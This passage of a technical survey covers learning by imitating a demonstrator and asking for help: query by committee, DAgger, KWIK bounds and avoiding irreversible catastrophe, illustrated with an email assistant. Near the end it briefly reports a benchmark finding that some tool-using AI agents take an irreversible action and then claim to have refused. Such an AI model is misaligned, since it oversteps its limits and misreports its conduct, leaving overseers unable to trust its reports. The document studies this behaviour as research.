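The guarantee also requires every query to yield at least g bits of information on average, whatever the earlier answers were. A label that halves the weight of the version space yields one bit. The labels of m random messages are unlikely to yield more than (d + 1) · log₂(em/d) bits in total, where d is the VC dimension and e is about 2.718. Since this total grows slowly with m and each query adds at least g bits on average, queries must become rarer as more messages arrive. With d = 10 and g = 0.672, the learner makes at most 373 queries in 10,000 messages, with probability above 99.9 percent. Reducing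 the permitted error from 5 percent to 0.5 percent raises the theorem's overall limit on queries only from about 3,400 to 3,800, although the limit on messages grows thirteenfold.

Freund and colleagues prove the value of 0.672, in any number of dimensions, for an idealized problem in which each rule is a point in a ball and each label gives the side of a random plane the point is on. Their bound on g for ordinary linear rules is much weaker. With ten features, it is at most 0.0035 bits even if the learner already knows the direction of the true weights to within about 26 degrees. Queries can also yield little information when exceptions are rare. If each of 1,000 equally likely rules accepts a different sender, the first query yields about 0.011 bits, and the theorem's limit is about 41,000 queries, compared with 999 for enumeration.

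A learner can gain a lot of information from every question and still not learn part of what the demonstrator would do. Suppose the demonstrator has one limit on meeting length for colleagues and another for clients. A learner that made up its own questions could gain a full bit from each one by halving the range of possible limits for colleagues, and never learn anything about clients. Query by committee avoids this because it chooses its questions from the messages that arrive.

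Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2011) show in *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning* that knowing the prior is especially valuable to a learner that must decide for itself when to stop asking. Such a learner can always improve on the known guarantees for learning from random labels if it knows the prior. For some simple problems, every such learner that doesn't know the prior fails to improve on those guarantees under at least one prior.

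### When the prior is wrong

Freund and colleagues also let the learner use an incorrect prior, provided that no set of rules is more than λ times as likely under the true prior as under the assumed one. No λ satisfies this condition if the assumed prior gives the demonstrator's rule zero weight. The limit on messages grows roughly with λ², but the limit on queries grows only with the logarithm of λ. In the example with d = 10 and 5 percent error, λ = 10 raises the limit on queries from about 3,400 to 4,200.

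In the worst case, a learner with the wrong prior can need many more questions than one with the true prior. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) gives an example in which the true prior puts all its weight on one rule, so a learner that knows this prior needs no questions. A learner whose prior gives some weight to every possible rule may have to ask about every input.

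Very small prior weights need not be a problem when the limit is on the average number of questions. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (2009) describes Sanjoy Dasgupta's result for a learner that chooses its own yes-or-no questions and always splits the remaining weight as evenly as it can. On average, this learner asks at most 4 ln(1/w) times as many questions as the best strategy, where w is the smallest weight in the prior. For 1,000 equal weights, this factor is about 28. A single rule with negligible weight would make it much larger, but *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows how to avoid this by raising every weight to at least about 1/|H|², where |H| is the number of rules. The rules whose weights are raised have a combined probability of at most 1/|H|, and none takes more than |H| questions to identify, so they add at most one question to the average.

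In *Structural query-by-committee*, Dasgupta and Tosh (2018) drop the assumption that the demonstrator's rule comes from the prior. Their guarantee is prior-weighted and contains ln(1/w*) instead of 1/w*. It also covers noisy labels, because the learner reduces the weight of a rule that disagrees with a label instead of eliminating it. The main condition is that, until the true rule has a large share of the weight, even the likelier answer to a query must, on average, contradict rules that hold some minimum share of the weight. If that share is one third, there are 1,000 rules and there is no noise, the true rule reaches the required weight within 216 queries, with 95 percent confidence. If the share is only 1/1,000, as it can be when the rules involve rare exceptions, the limit is about 24 million queries. Dasgupta and Tosh expect a more careful proof to lower this limit.

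### Demonstrators who act at random

If the demonstrator's policy is stochastic, meaning that she chooses each action with some probability, a single reply may not rule out any policy, so a learner that enumerates policies can keep asking forever. The general theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers stochastic policies, even when the list of policies is infinite.

Suppose one policy accepts a kind of message half the time and another accepts it 51 percent of the time. With equal prior weights and α at 10^−4, the imitator queries with probability 1 percent. Each answer is weak evidence, so if the first policy is the true one, the imitator needs about 46,000 queries, spread over 4.6 million messages, before it drops the second. One query would be enough to separate two deterministic policies. The sum of the cubed query probabilities, however, is only about 4.6. Halving the gap between the policies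 would quadruple the number of queries but leave that sum unchanged. So no limit on the number of queries can hold for every such pair, but a limit on the sum of the cubes can.

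## What changes when the learner's actions decide what it sees next?

Most of the guarantees so far count errors and questions one message at a time, but an assistant's reply also influences the messages that follow. Suppose the email assistant negotiates to hire a conference venue over 50 messages. If it agrees to a deposit that the demonstrator would have refused, the venue then asks how she will pay. She has never had to answer that question, so the assistant has no example to follow and may well make another mistake.

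In imitation learning, a state is a situation the learner faces, and an episode is a run from start to finish. Behavior cloning, the simplest method, fits a policy to recordings of the demonstrator's episodes, which contain only the states she reached.

### How errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result about behavior cloning. A policy that errs in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states can make up to L²ε mistakes in an episode of L steps. With L = 50 messages and ε = 0.1 percent, the assistant would average 0.05 mistakes per negotiation if a mistake in one message didn't affect later ones. In the worst case, all the errors in the demonstrator's states fall on the first message. The assistant then gets that message wrong 5 percent of the time, which averages to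 0.1 percent over the 50 messages. If it never recovers from a wrong first message, it makes 50 mistakes in that negotiation. The average is then 2.5 mistakes per negotiation.

Ross and colleagues observed the problem when they trained a program to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game. A program that learned only from a person's laps didn't improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planning program it imitated always jumped from further away.

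### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The demonstrator handles some episodes, and the learner fits a policy to her actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy, and the demonstrator labels every state it reaches with the action she would have taken.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones, fits a new policy to the whole collection and returns to step 2.

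Each new policy leads to different states, so a guarantee for inputs drawn from one fixed distribution doesn't apply. But DAgger can be treated as online learning, where the loss in each round is the current policy's error rate in the states it reaches. For some online algorithms, average regret tends to zero for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary, so it also does for the losses that the learner's own policies produce. After enough rounds, at least one of those policies has an error rate in its own states that is barely higher than the best policy in the class has on the states collected over all rounds.

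If that error rate is ε, the policy's loss per episode exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about uLε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if she takes over immediately afterwards. If she could always rescue the negotiation with only that one mistake lost, u would be 1 and the average would be back to 0.05. If a wrong action could ruin the rest of the episode even with her in charge, u could be as large as L, and DAgger's bound would be no better than behavior cloning's.

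KWIK and mistake bounds still hold when the learner's actions affect what it sees next, for the same reason. Enumeration avoids the problem if the demonstrator is deterministic and her policy is in the class. The learner then takes only actions she would take, so it reaches only states she would reach.

The argument for DAgger has a gap when the human's policy is outside the learner's policy class. An adversary in online learning normally has to fix the loss before the learner makes its random choice, but in DAgger the loss depends on the policy just chosen. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) constructs a three-step environment in which every policy in the class has a loss of at least 2/3 on the states it visits itself. The best single policy in hindsight has an average loss of at most 1/2 on the states the learner visited, so regret grows in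 proportion to the number of rounds. Li and Zhang's remedy is to draw a new policy from a weighted mixture at every step instead of once per round.

In the kart game, DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent of characters. In that task, the learner's predictions affect only one part of the next input, the previous letter.

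These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of better-placed labels from that of more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two effects for a policy that retrieves objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels, the policy succeeded in 66.7 percent of test scenes when all the labels came from the demonstrator's episodes, and in 87.8 percent when some came from states the learner had reached. With 111,555 labels, all from the demonstrator's episodes, it succeeded in only 78.8 percent.

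### When recordings are enough

The L²ε bound starts from an error rate per state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that analyzing whole episodes gives a much better guarantee for behavior cloning. The short PAC proof for a finite class shows why, if the demonstrator is deterministic and her policy is in the class. Each recorded negotiation counts as one example, so by the earlier calculation for 1,024 policies, 199 negotiations are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, a policy that departs from hers in at most 5 percent of negotiations, however long they are. Even if all 50 messages are wrong in each of those negotiations, the policy makes at most 2.5 mistakes per negotiation on average, and this bound grows with L instead of L².

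Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this in the number of episodes it needs. The result assumes that all steps share one policy. If each step has a separate policy to learn, behavior cloning's growth with L² returns, and interaction can help. For demonstrators who act at random, growth with L² is sometimes unavoidable. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to episode length, the cloned policy did no worse on longer episodes. Foster and colleagues still think interaction probably helps in practice and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when.

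One possible explanation is the unit of cost. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead of episodes. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs its current policy for an episode, picks one of the states at random and asks only about that one. If the demonstrator is deterministic, her policy is in the class and she could recover from any wrong action at a cost of μ, the loss per episode after N labels is at most

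μL(ln|H| + 2 ln(1/δ))/N.

With μ = 1, 1,024 policies and 95 percent confidence, 646 labels bring STAGGER's loss down to one mistake per 50-message negotiation. For the same guarantee, the whole-episode calculation gives 497 recorded negotiations for behavior cloning, or 24,850 labeled messages. But the demonstrator would have answered most of those messages anyway, while STAGGER interrupts her for every label. If one interruption burdens her more than about 38 recorded replies, the recordings are less of a burden overall. In simulated robot control with episodes of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

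### Choosing which states to ask about

DAgger asks about every state and STAGGER about a random one, so neither uses the learner's uncertainty. Judah, Fern and Dietterich, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012), try to use existing active learners, which choose their questions from a supply of typical inputs. In imitation, the typical inputs are the states the demonstrator would reach, and the learner can't find those without asking her what to do at every step.

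Their algorithm, RAIL, uses a simulator to get around this. In each of L rounds, it simulates the previous round's policy. An active learner then asks about selected states from those runs and produces the next policy. They prove that after round t, the policy mostly agrees with the demonstrator for the first t steps of an episode. If each round's error rate is ε, the final policy loses at most L³ε per episode.

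This is worse than the L²ε bound for behavior cloning, but for some classes an active learner can reach a much smaller ε, because the number of labels it needs grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. For a loss of 1 over 50 steps, ignoring constants, RAIL needs about 600 labels, compared with 125,000 for behavior cloning under the older analysis. The analysis by Foster and colleagues reduces the behavior cloning figure to about 2,500, so RAIL's advantage is smaller than it first appeared. RAIL also requires a deterministic demonstrator and a simulator, and a simulator of a person's correspondents is rarely available.

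A practical version of RAIL learned to balance a pole on a moving cart with 30 to 35 questions, while a learner that asked about every state in the demonstrator's own episodes needed about 100. A method that asked about the most uncertain states anywhere in the state space did badly because it asked about states where the pole could no longer be kept from falling. Another method asked whenever its confidence fell below an automatically adjusted threshold. It learned quickly but became confident too early, stopped asking and never reached the best performance.

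### KWIK learners in an environment

In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison let the learner observe rewards, which an imitator does not see, so it can do better than its demonstrator. The learner also learns a model of the environment that may both abstain and make a limited number of mistakes, as in the work of Sayedi and colleagues. Where the model abstains (outputs ⊥), the learner assumes the highest possible reward and explores to find out. This suits facts it can learn by trial, such as how often an action fails. But a lock with n binary switches could take 2^n attempts to open, while one demonstration reveals the combination.

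Before each episode, the learner announces the reward it expects. The demonstrator shows it an episode only if this is well below what she would achieve, because a pessimistic learner might never try the action that would correct its error, while an overconfident one can discover its error alone. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations and the number of poor steps between them are both at most polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes and a few parameters of the problem. In a simulated block-stacking task, their learner needed just one demonstration in 28 of 30 trials. A learner that relied on mistake bounds alone kept receiving demonstrations for several more episodes, and a pure KWIK learner spent exponentially long exploring.

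This exploration is acceptable only if the learner's failed attempts do little harm. Nagarajan and Ravindran, in *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead propose that a learner that imitates a demonstrator should ask her whenever it outputs ⊥. The learner then needs neither a simulator nor observed rewards, and it asks only about states it reaches. It tries to infer the rewards that explain the demonstrator's choices, assuming that an action's long-run value is a weighted sum of known features.

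In each state, the learner goes through the actions and keeps the better of each pair. If it can't tell which is better, it asks the human. Exact answers could require endless questions about actions of nearly equal value, so Nagarajan and Ravindran let the learner choose the worse action any number of times when the two values differ by at most ε/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions. The errors in the k − 1 comparisons then add up to at most ε, so an action that the learner picks without asking is within ε of the best.

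They prove a limit on the number of questions only when a single number describes each comparison. The learner divides the range of that number into 2/ε segments and asks on the order of (1/ε²) ln(2/(εδ)) questions in each. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the total is on the order of 7,600 questions. They leave open how to build such a learner for comparisons described by more than one number.

### RAVIOLI

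*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* bounds the number of queries for general classes and noisy demonstrators. Its imitation algorithm, RAVIOLI, runs for T episodes of L steps, with a separate copy of SAGE, the paper's selective sampler, for each of the L steps. At each step, the learner first takes the action it estimates to be most likely, which determines the next state. As in SAGE, it then queries the demonstrator only if the estimated margin is small compared with the width, the largest distance between its estimate and any still-plausible function.

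A query therefore doesn't prevent a mistake, because the learner has already acted. It only improves later episodes.

The learner competes with the ideal policy, which always takes the demonstrator's likelier action. Regret is the reward that the ideal policy would have earned in the same episodes, minus the learner's own. The learner never sees the rewards, and the environment may change from one episode to the next, even adversarially. Let M_ε be the number of steps, over all the episodes, at which the ideal policy would be in a state with margin at most ε. Let Reg_h and E_h be the oracle's regret and the eluder dimension for step h. Apart from constants and logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that, for every ε,

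- the regret is at most L · M_ε + (L/ε²) · (Reg₁ + … + Reg_L);
- the number of queries is at most L · M_ε + (L/ε²) · (Reg₁E₁ + … + Reg_L E_L).

Suppose a negotiation takes ten messages, each step has 1,024 candidate functions, and every margin on the ideal path is at least 20 percent. The regret is then on the order of 17,000, equivalent to 1,700 completely failed negotiations, no matter how many negotiations the assistant conducts. The assistant makes on the order of 170,000 queries if the eluder dimension is 10, and 18 million if it is 1,023.

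M_ε counts only states that the ideal policy would visit, although the learner may visit many others. This is enough because the learner's negotiation passes through the same states as the ideal policy's until the two first take different actions. If the margin at that step is at most ε, M_ε includes the step. If the margin is larger, the oracle's guarantee limits the learner to about Reg_h/ε² such errors, as with SAGE. After the two diverge, the learner may reach states in which the demonstrator would be guessing, but this affects only the rest of that episode, so the learner loses at most on the order of L in reward and makes at most L further queries.

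Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a driver who is confident in ordinary traffic but not in emergencies she rarely faces. DAgger's guarantee would require her to give clear answers in those emergencies too if the learner gets into them.

### Recordings of an inconsistent demonstrator

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be useless if the demonstrator is inconsistent. In their example, each episode is a path down a binary tree with L levels of choices, and one of the 2^L endpoints has a higher reward than the rest. At each junction on the path to that endpoint, the demonstrator picks the correct branch with probability 3/4. Suppose her choices elsewhere reveal nothing about this path.

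A recording follows the whole path with probability (3/4)^L. With 50 levels, this happens about once in 1.8 million recordings, and the learner needs a recording that reaches the last junction to learn which way to turn there. The paper puts the required number of recordings at 2^L, but one case in the proof supports only about (4/3)^L, which is still exponential. A learner that can ask can instead go to the first junction, ask there in 56 episodes, follow the majority answer, and do the same at each later junction. With 50 levels, this takes 2,800 questions and finds the whole path with at least 95 percent probability.

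This is consistent with the result that recordings are often enough. Foster and colleagues compare the learner with what the demonstrator actually does, and she hardly ever reaches the special endpoint herself. Sekhari and colleagues compare the learner with a more consistent version of her. An assistant that only has to reproduce her behavior, including its inconsistencies, doesn't have to solve this problem.

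### The Cartpole test

Sekhari and colleagues tested a simplified RAVIOLI on Cartpole, the same pole-balancing task, where the maximum score is 500. They trained a policy that reached this score, then made one, two, three or five demonstrators from it. Each demonstrator copied the policy while the cart was in a particular range of positions and acted at random elsewhere. When there were two or more demonstrators, none could balance the pole alone, but together they covered the whole range.

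With one demonstrator, RAVIOLI improved more slowly than DAgger but made far fewer queries. With any number of demonstrators, it outperformed a version that asked at every step when both had made the same number of queries. A rival method, which simulated each demonstrator and copied the one with the highest score, failed with two or more demonstrators. The tested program used a small neural network and estimated the width by adding a penalty to its training objective. The theorem doesn't cover this method of estimating the width, and a penalty that was too weak mostly led to poor scores.

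### Recent work

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the demonstrator's answers are noisy, some problems require at least ηL/(512(1 − η)²ε²) episodes, even if the learner can interact with her. Here η is the noise level and ε is the permitted regret. Interaction can prevent the number of episodes from growing exponentially in these problems, but it must still grow at least in proportion to L.

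*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) models how valuable each action is to the demonstrator. Its algorithm makes on the order of L³Q²/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the class, where L is the episode length, Q is a bound on the action values and ε is the permitted loss. For ten-step episodes with values up to 10 and a permitted loss of 1, the formula gives 100,000. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner that may stop when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. For demonstrators who act at random, its upper bound on the number of labeled examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴, while its lower bound for a single step grows as 1/ε³.

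Researchers have also applied DAgger to language models that take many actions in a row, usually with a stronger model as the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the states such a model reaches increasingly differ from the demonstrator's as an episode goes on. To address this, it lets the learner begin an episode and has the demonstrator finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) switches between learner and demonstrator from turn to turn and reports consistent gains on held-out programming tasks for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

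Other methods ask about fewer states because a person has limited time to label them, even if another model may be able to label many. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the learner finishes each episode, then sends the demonstrator a batch of the states that earlier labels cover poorly. Before requesting help, the method in *When and What to Teach* (2026), which is for agents that use websites, estimates from past outcomes whether the demonstrator could resolve the current failure.

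*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a learner that asks when an estimate crosses a threshold is only as reliable as that estimate. HG-DAgger instead lets the demonstrator decide when to take over, but she then has to watch the learner as it works. With an email assistant, that would take much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

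## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

In most of the guarantees so far, regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of messages, T. If it grows like √T, an assistant can make 1,000 errors in a million messages, an error rate of 0.1 percent. But if the email assistant also approves payment requests, and one wrong payment could bankrupt the demonstrator, she needs a limit on the chance that it ever approves such a payment.

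### Survival over a long run

Suppose the chance of a fatal error on message t is 1/t, starting with the second message. The chance of surviving all T messages is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the product is (T + 1)/(2T), which never falls below one half.

| Chance of a fatal error on message t | Sum of these chances over 10,000 messages | Survival | Survival if the demonstrator handles the first 100 messages |
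|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 8.8 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1/t² | 0.64 | 50% | 99% |

Both error rates tend to zero, but only the second has a finite sum. Over a million messages, the 99 percent does not change, while the 1 percent falls to 0.01 percent.

### The product objective

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* aims to maximize the chance of surviving the whole run. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving every round. Regret is the demonstrator's product minus the learner's, which measures the extra risk of letting the learner act. The learner never observes payoffs, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, and the demonstrator's answer to a query is also the action taken in that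 round.

The total regret and the share of messages on which the learner asks must both tend to zero as T grows. Total risk can't shrink during a run, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that regret must instead be smaller for runs planned to be longer, and the learner can use the planned length to decide how cautious to be. The 1/t² schedule fails this test because its total risk is about 50 percent for any long run. A learner that kept the risk of each message to 1/T^1.5 would pass, with a total risk of at most 1 percent over 10,000 messages and 0.1 percent over a million.

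The learner also needs a way to apply an answer to messages it hasn't asked about. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that taking the demonstrator's action for input x′ when facing input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most c times the distance between x and x′, for some constant c. If c is 1 and two messages are 0.001 apart, reusing the demonstrator's answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

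Whether this holds depends on how the designer measures distance. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. A suitable measure would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Fraud has the same problem, since a fake invoice may differ from a real one only in the account number.

### Why a few questions are not enough

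Even with local generalization, a learner that asks about a vanishing share of messages can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses many small, unrelated problems. Suppose each payment request is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and this range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides whether approving or declining is safe. The other answer is fatal with probability 1 in 20,000 at the middle of the section, and this risk falls to zero at the edges. Neighboring sections can therefore have opposite safe answers without violating local generalization for c = 1.

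An assistant that asks 100 questions learns the safe answer in at most 100 sections. In the other sections it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time on average. Its chance of surviving a million requests is about four in a million, while the demonstrator would be certain to survive.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than T. With a million sections, each wrong answer would carry so little risk that an assistant that was always wrong would still have about a 78 percent chance of surviving. For any learner whose share of questions tends to zero, we can choose the number of sections for each T so that the worst-case regret tends to 1, even if the learner knows c and every input in advance.

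### When asking works

The VC dimension of the policy class in that proof equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. The paper's positive result covers classes with finite Littlestone dimension for any inputs, and classes with finite VC dimension for smooth inputs. Inputs are smooth if an adversary chooses only the distribution of each one and can't concentrate it too much. For example, the limit might be that no set of messages is more than ten times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

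The algorithm uses label-efficient prediction, with policies as the advisers. It asks the demonstrator about some messages at random and draws a policy by weight for each of the rest. It then looks for a stored message that is close to the new one and to which the demonstrator gave the same answer as the chosen policy. If it finds one, it acts on the policy's answer. Otherwise, it treats the message as unfamiliar, forwards it to the demonstrator and stores her reply.

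The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Suppose a single number describes each message, c is 1 and T is a million. The algorithm then asks at random 10 percent of the time and treats stored messages within 0.0001 as close. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.01 percent to the risk, so together they add at most about 1 percent.

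With n numbers per message, regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both get worse quickly as n grows. For n = 10 and a million messages, the formulas give an extra risk of 52 percent and queries on 72 percent of messages.

A second algorithm handles a class that ordinary mistake bounds don't cover. Suppose the demonstrator approves payments up to some limit, which can be any real number between 0 and 1, and an adversary chooses the amounts. The algorithm divides the range into small intervals, asks the demonstrator once in each and reuses the answer. After using an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. With 20,000 starting intervals, a million requests and c = 1, it asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 1 percent to the risk.

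The bisecting adversary can still keep causing mistakes, but on amounts closer and closer to her limit, where the wrong answer is hardly more dangerous than the right one. The paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses the exact inputs.

### Comparison with KWIK

KWIK limits the probability of even one inaccurate answer over the whole run to δ. If the demonstrator's answers are safe and every wrong answer is fatal, a KWIK learner therefore avoids a fatal mistake with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the run. For a finite class of deterministic policies, enumeration makes no mistakes and needs no notion of distance. But an infinite class of accept-or-decline rules has no finite KWIK bound. The catastrophe result covers many such classes by permitting mistakes that do little harm.

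Without local generalization, every mistake could be fatal, and the learner would again have to meet KWIK's standard. The paper proves that this standard sometimes cannot be met with few questions, even when inputs are random and the VC dimension is 2. Suppose the demonstrator approves only amounts in one of 10,000 narrow ranges, and the assistant may ask 100 questions. The assistant has at most a 1 percent chance of finding the range, yet about 100 of a million requests will fall there, so it has about a 99 percent chance of making at least one fatal mistake.

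KWIK's other parameter, ε, offers less protection, because errors within ε add up over a run. If each of 10,000 approved payments carries a 0.1 percent risk of an irreversible mistake that the learner has missed, the chance of avoiding one throughout the run is about 0.005 percent. The Bayesian imitator's bound on unlikely events applies to whole runs, but it depends on a prior.

### Environments that never reset

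The learner must also do useful work while avoiding catastrophe, since an assistant that never pays anyone might keep the business solvent but slowly ruin it. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to a learner that must also earn reward in an environment where each action affects the next state. The learner gets a single run, without the restarts between episodes that DAgger has, and some states may be impossible to leave.

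Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learner can reliably choose the better action without help. Many definitions of regret also fail to capture the lasting loss from the wrong choice, because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the states the learner reaches, and in the bad state all actions are equally poor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the learner and one by the demonstrator.

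Their proof shows that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The learner never sees payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that represent the chance of reaching particular states. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its chance of being in any given set of states stays within about R of the demonstrator's. Over T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, its total reward is therefore at most about T · R below the demonstrator's.

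The final theorem bounds both lost reward and queries by the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), omitting the same kinds of factors as before. With n = 1 and a million steps, each bound is about 32,000, or 3 percent of the maximum. With n = 10, the bounds don't fall to 10 percent of the maximum until about 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely below linear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs exact distances, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

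The demonstrator must follow a fixed, deterministic policy from a class the learner knows, and she must be available at every step. She need not be optimal or even safe, but the worse she performs, the weaker the guarantee. In familiar states, the learner acts on its own predictions and may take an action she would not take there, but only if she took it in a similar state. The learner cannot deliberately improve on her because it never observes rewards.

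### Doing better than the demonstrator

In an earlier paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) allows the learner to do more than copy the demonstrator. He assumes that the demonstrator never enters a trap (a state that permanently lowers the achievable reward) and that she takes the best action with at least some small probability. The learner considers N hypotheses about the environment and the demonstrator. It regularly samples one according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the demonstrator might take it under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible. Otherwise, it hands over to her.

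This learner approaches the best achievable reward, even if the demonstrator usually does worse. For a planning horizon of a million steps, the main terms give a loss of about 3 percent and 32 handovers. But the bounds on lost reward and handovers both contain a factor of N^1.5, which is about 32,000 for 1,000 hypotheses, so the bound on lost reward is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps. The proof requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

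Ebtekar and Cohen's reward-seeking agent hands control to a demonstrator in novel situations because it can't rule out a huge loss, of size M. Its prior allows for this loss, but the loss never occurs. They prove that if M is at least 2^(K+C), the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a demonstrator does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant.

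The required M doubles with every bit needed to describe the event. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, M exceeds 10^30 even without C, and the limit on handovers for safety grows in proportion to M. The agent treats good novelties like bad ones, so it also can't achieve a simple kind of success that no demonstrator has achieved.

### Acting without a demonstrator

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has nobody to ask. It can abstain, which earns nothing and reveals nothing, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The paper assumes the policy does well on one known typical input and that rewards change gradually with distance from that input. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret if very unusual inputs are common enough. If every input is very unusual,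 no algorithm can safely learn when to act.

Their own algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the typical input, or about 14 for a million rounds. It divides this region into small cubes and stops acting in a cube once the results there are clearly bad. Its average regret tends to zero when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Because it learns from harmful but tolerable mistakes, it is better suited to an assistant that can risk small losses than to one for which any error is fatal.

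Researchers have also tested whether language models stop before doing harm. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

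The averages don't show how much the models differed. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of tasks under the stricter instruction and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, whereas Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness could not fall much, since most models scored about 1 out of 3 before the change. One of the tested models, Qwen3-32B, assigned all the scores, including its own.

All of the theory assumes that a learner abstains before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that some agents take an irreversible action first and then claim to have refused. The benchmark therefore checks the record of what each agent did as well as its final reply.

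## What survives when no hypothesis is exactly right?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that no model of a person is exact. Yet most guarantees against mistakes assume realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. A single departure from the rules in the class can invalidate these guarantees.

### How one exception misleads enumeration

Suppose the demonstrator accepts meetings of up to 45 minutes and declines longer ones, except that she always accepts her accountant's two-hour review. The assistant's hypotheses are the 481 possible limits on length, and none makes an exception for the accountant. The assistant uses enumeration, so it answers only when all the remaining limits agree.

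If the accountant first writes after the assistant has narrowed the limit to about 45 minutes, the assistant declines the review every time without asking, which does little damage.

If the accountant's message comes first, the assistant forwards it and the demonstrator accepts. The assistant then eliminates every limit below 120 minutes, including the one she otherwise follows, and accepts all later meetings of up to 120 minutes without asking. If three invitations in ten are for 46 to 119 minutes, it wrongly accepts 300 of the next 1,000. It still asks about longer meetings, but her answers don't reveal the error because she declines those meetings, as a 120-minute limit predicts.

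*Agnostic Active Learning* describes the general problem: when no hypothesis is perfect, a single query can eliminate the best one available.

### Agnostic KWIK

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) covers the case where the true function lies outside the class. The learner knows a number Δ such that some function in the class is within Δ of the truth. According to Gangrade and colleagues, the number of abstentions remains limited, but answers may be off by slightly more than 2Δ. If the best policy in the class is always within 5 percentage points of the demonstrator's probability of accepting, the assistant's estimates may be off by slightly more than 10 points.

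A variant of enumeration shows where the factor of 2 comes from. For a finite class without noise, the learner keeps every function that has stayed within Δ of all the answers so far. It then compares the highest and lowest values that these functions give a new input:

- If the values are at most 2Δ apart, the learner answers with the midpoint. The best function is within Δ of the midpoint and the truth is within Δ of the best function, so the answer is off by at most 2Δ.
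- If they are further apart, the learner abstains. The correct value can't be within Δ of both, so the learner eliminates at least one function.

The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of functions.

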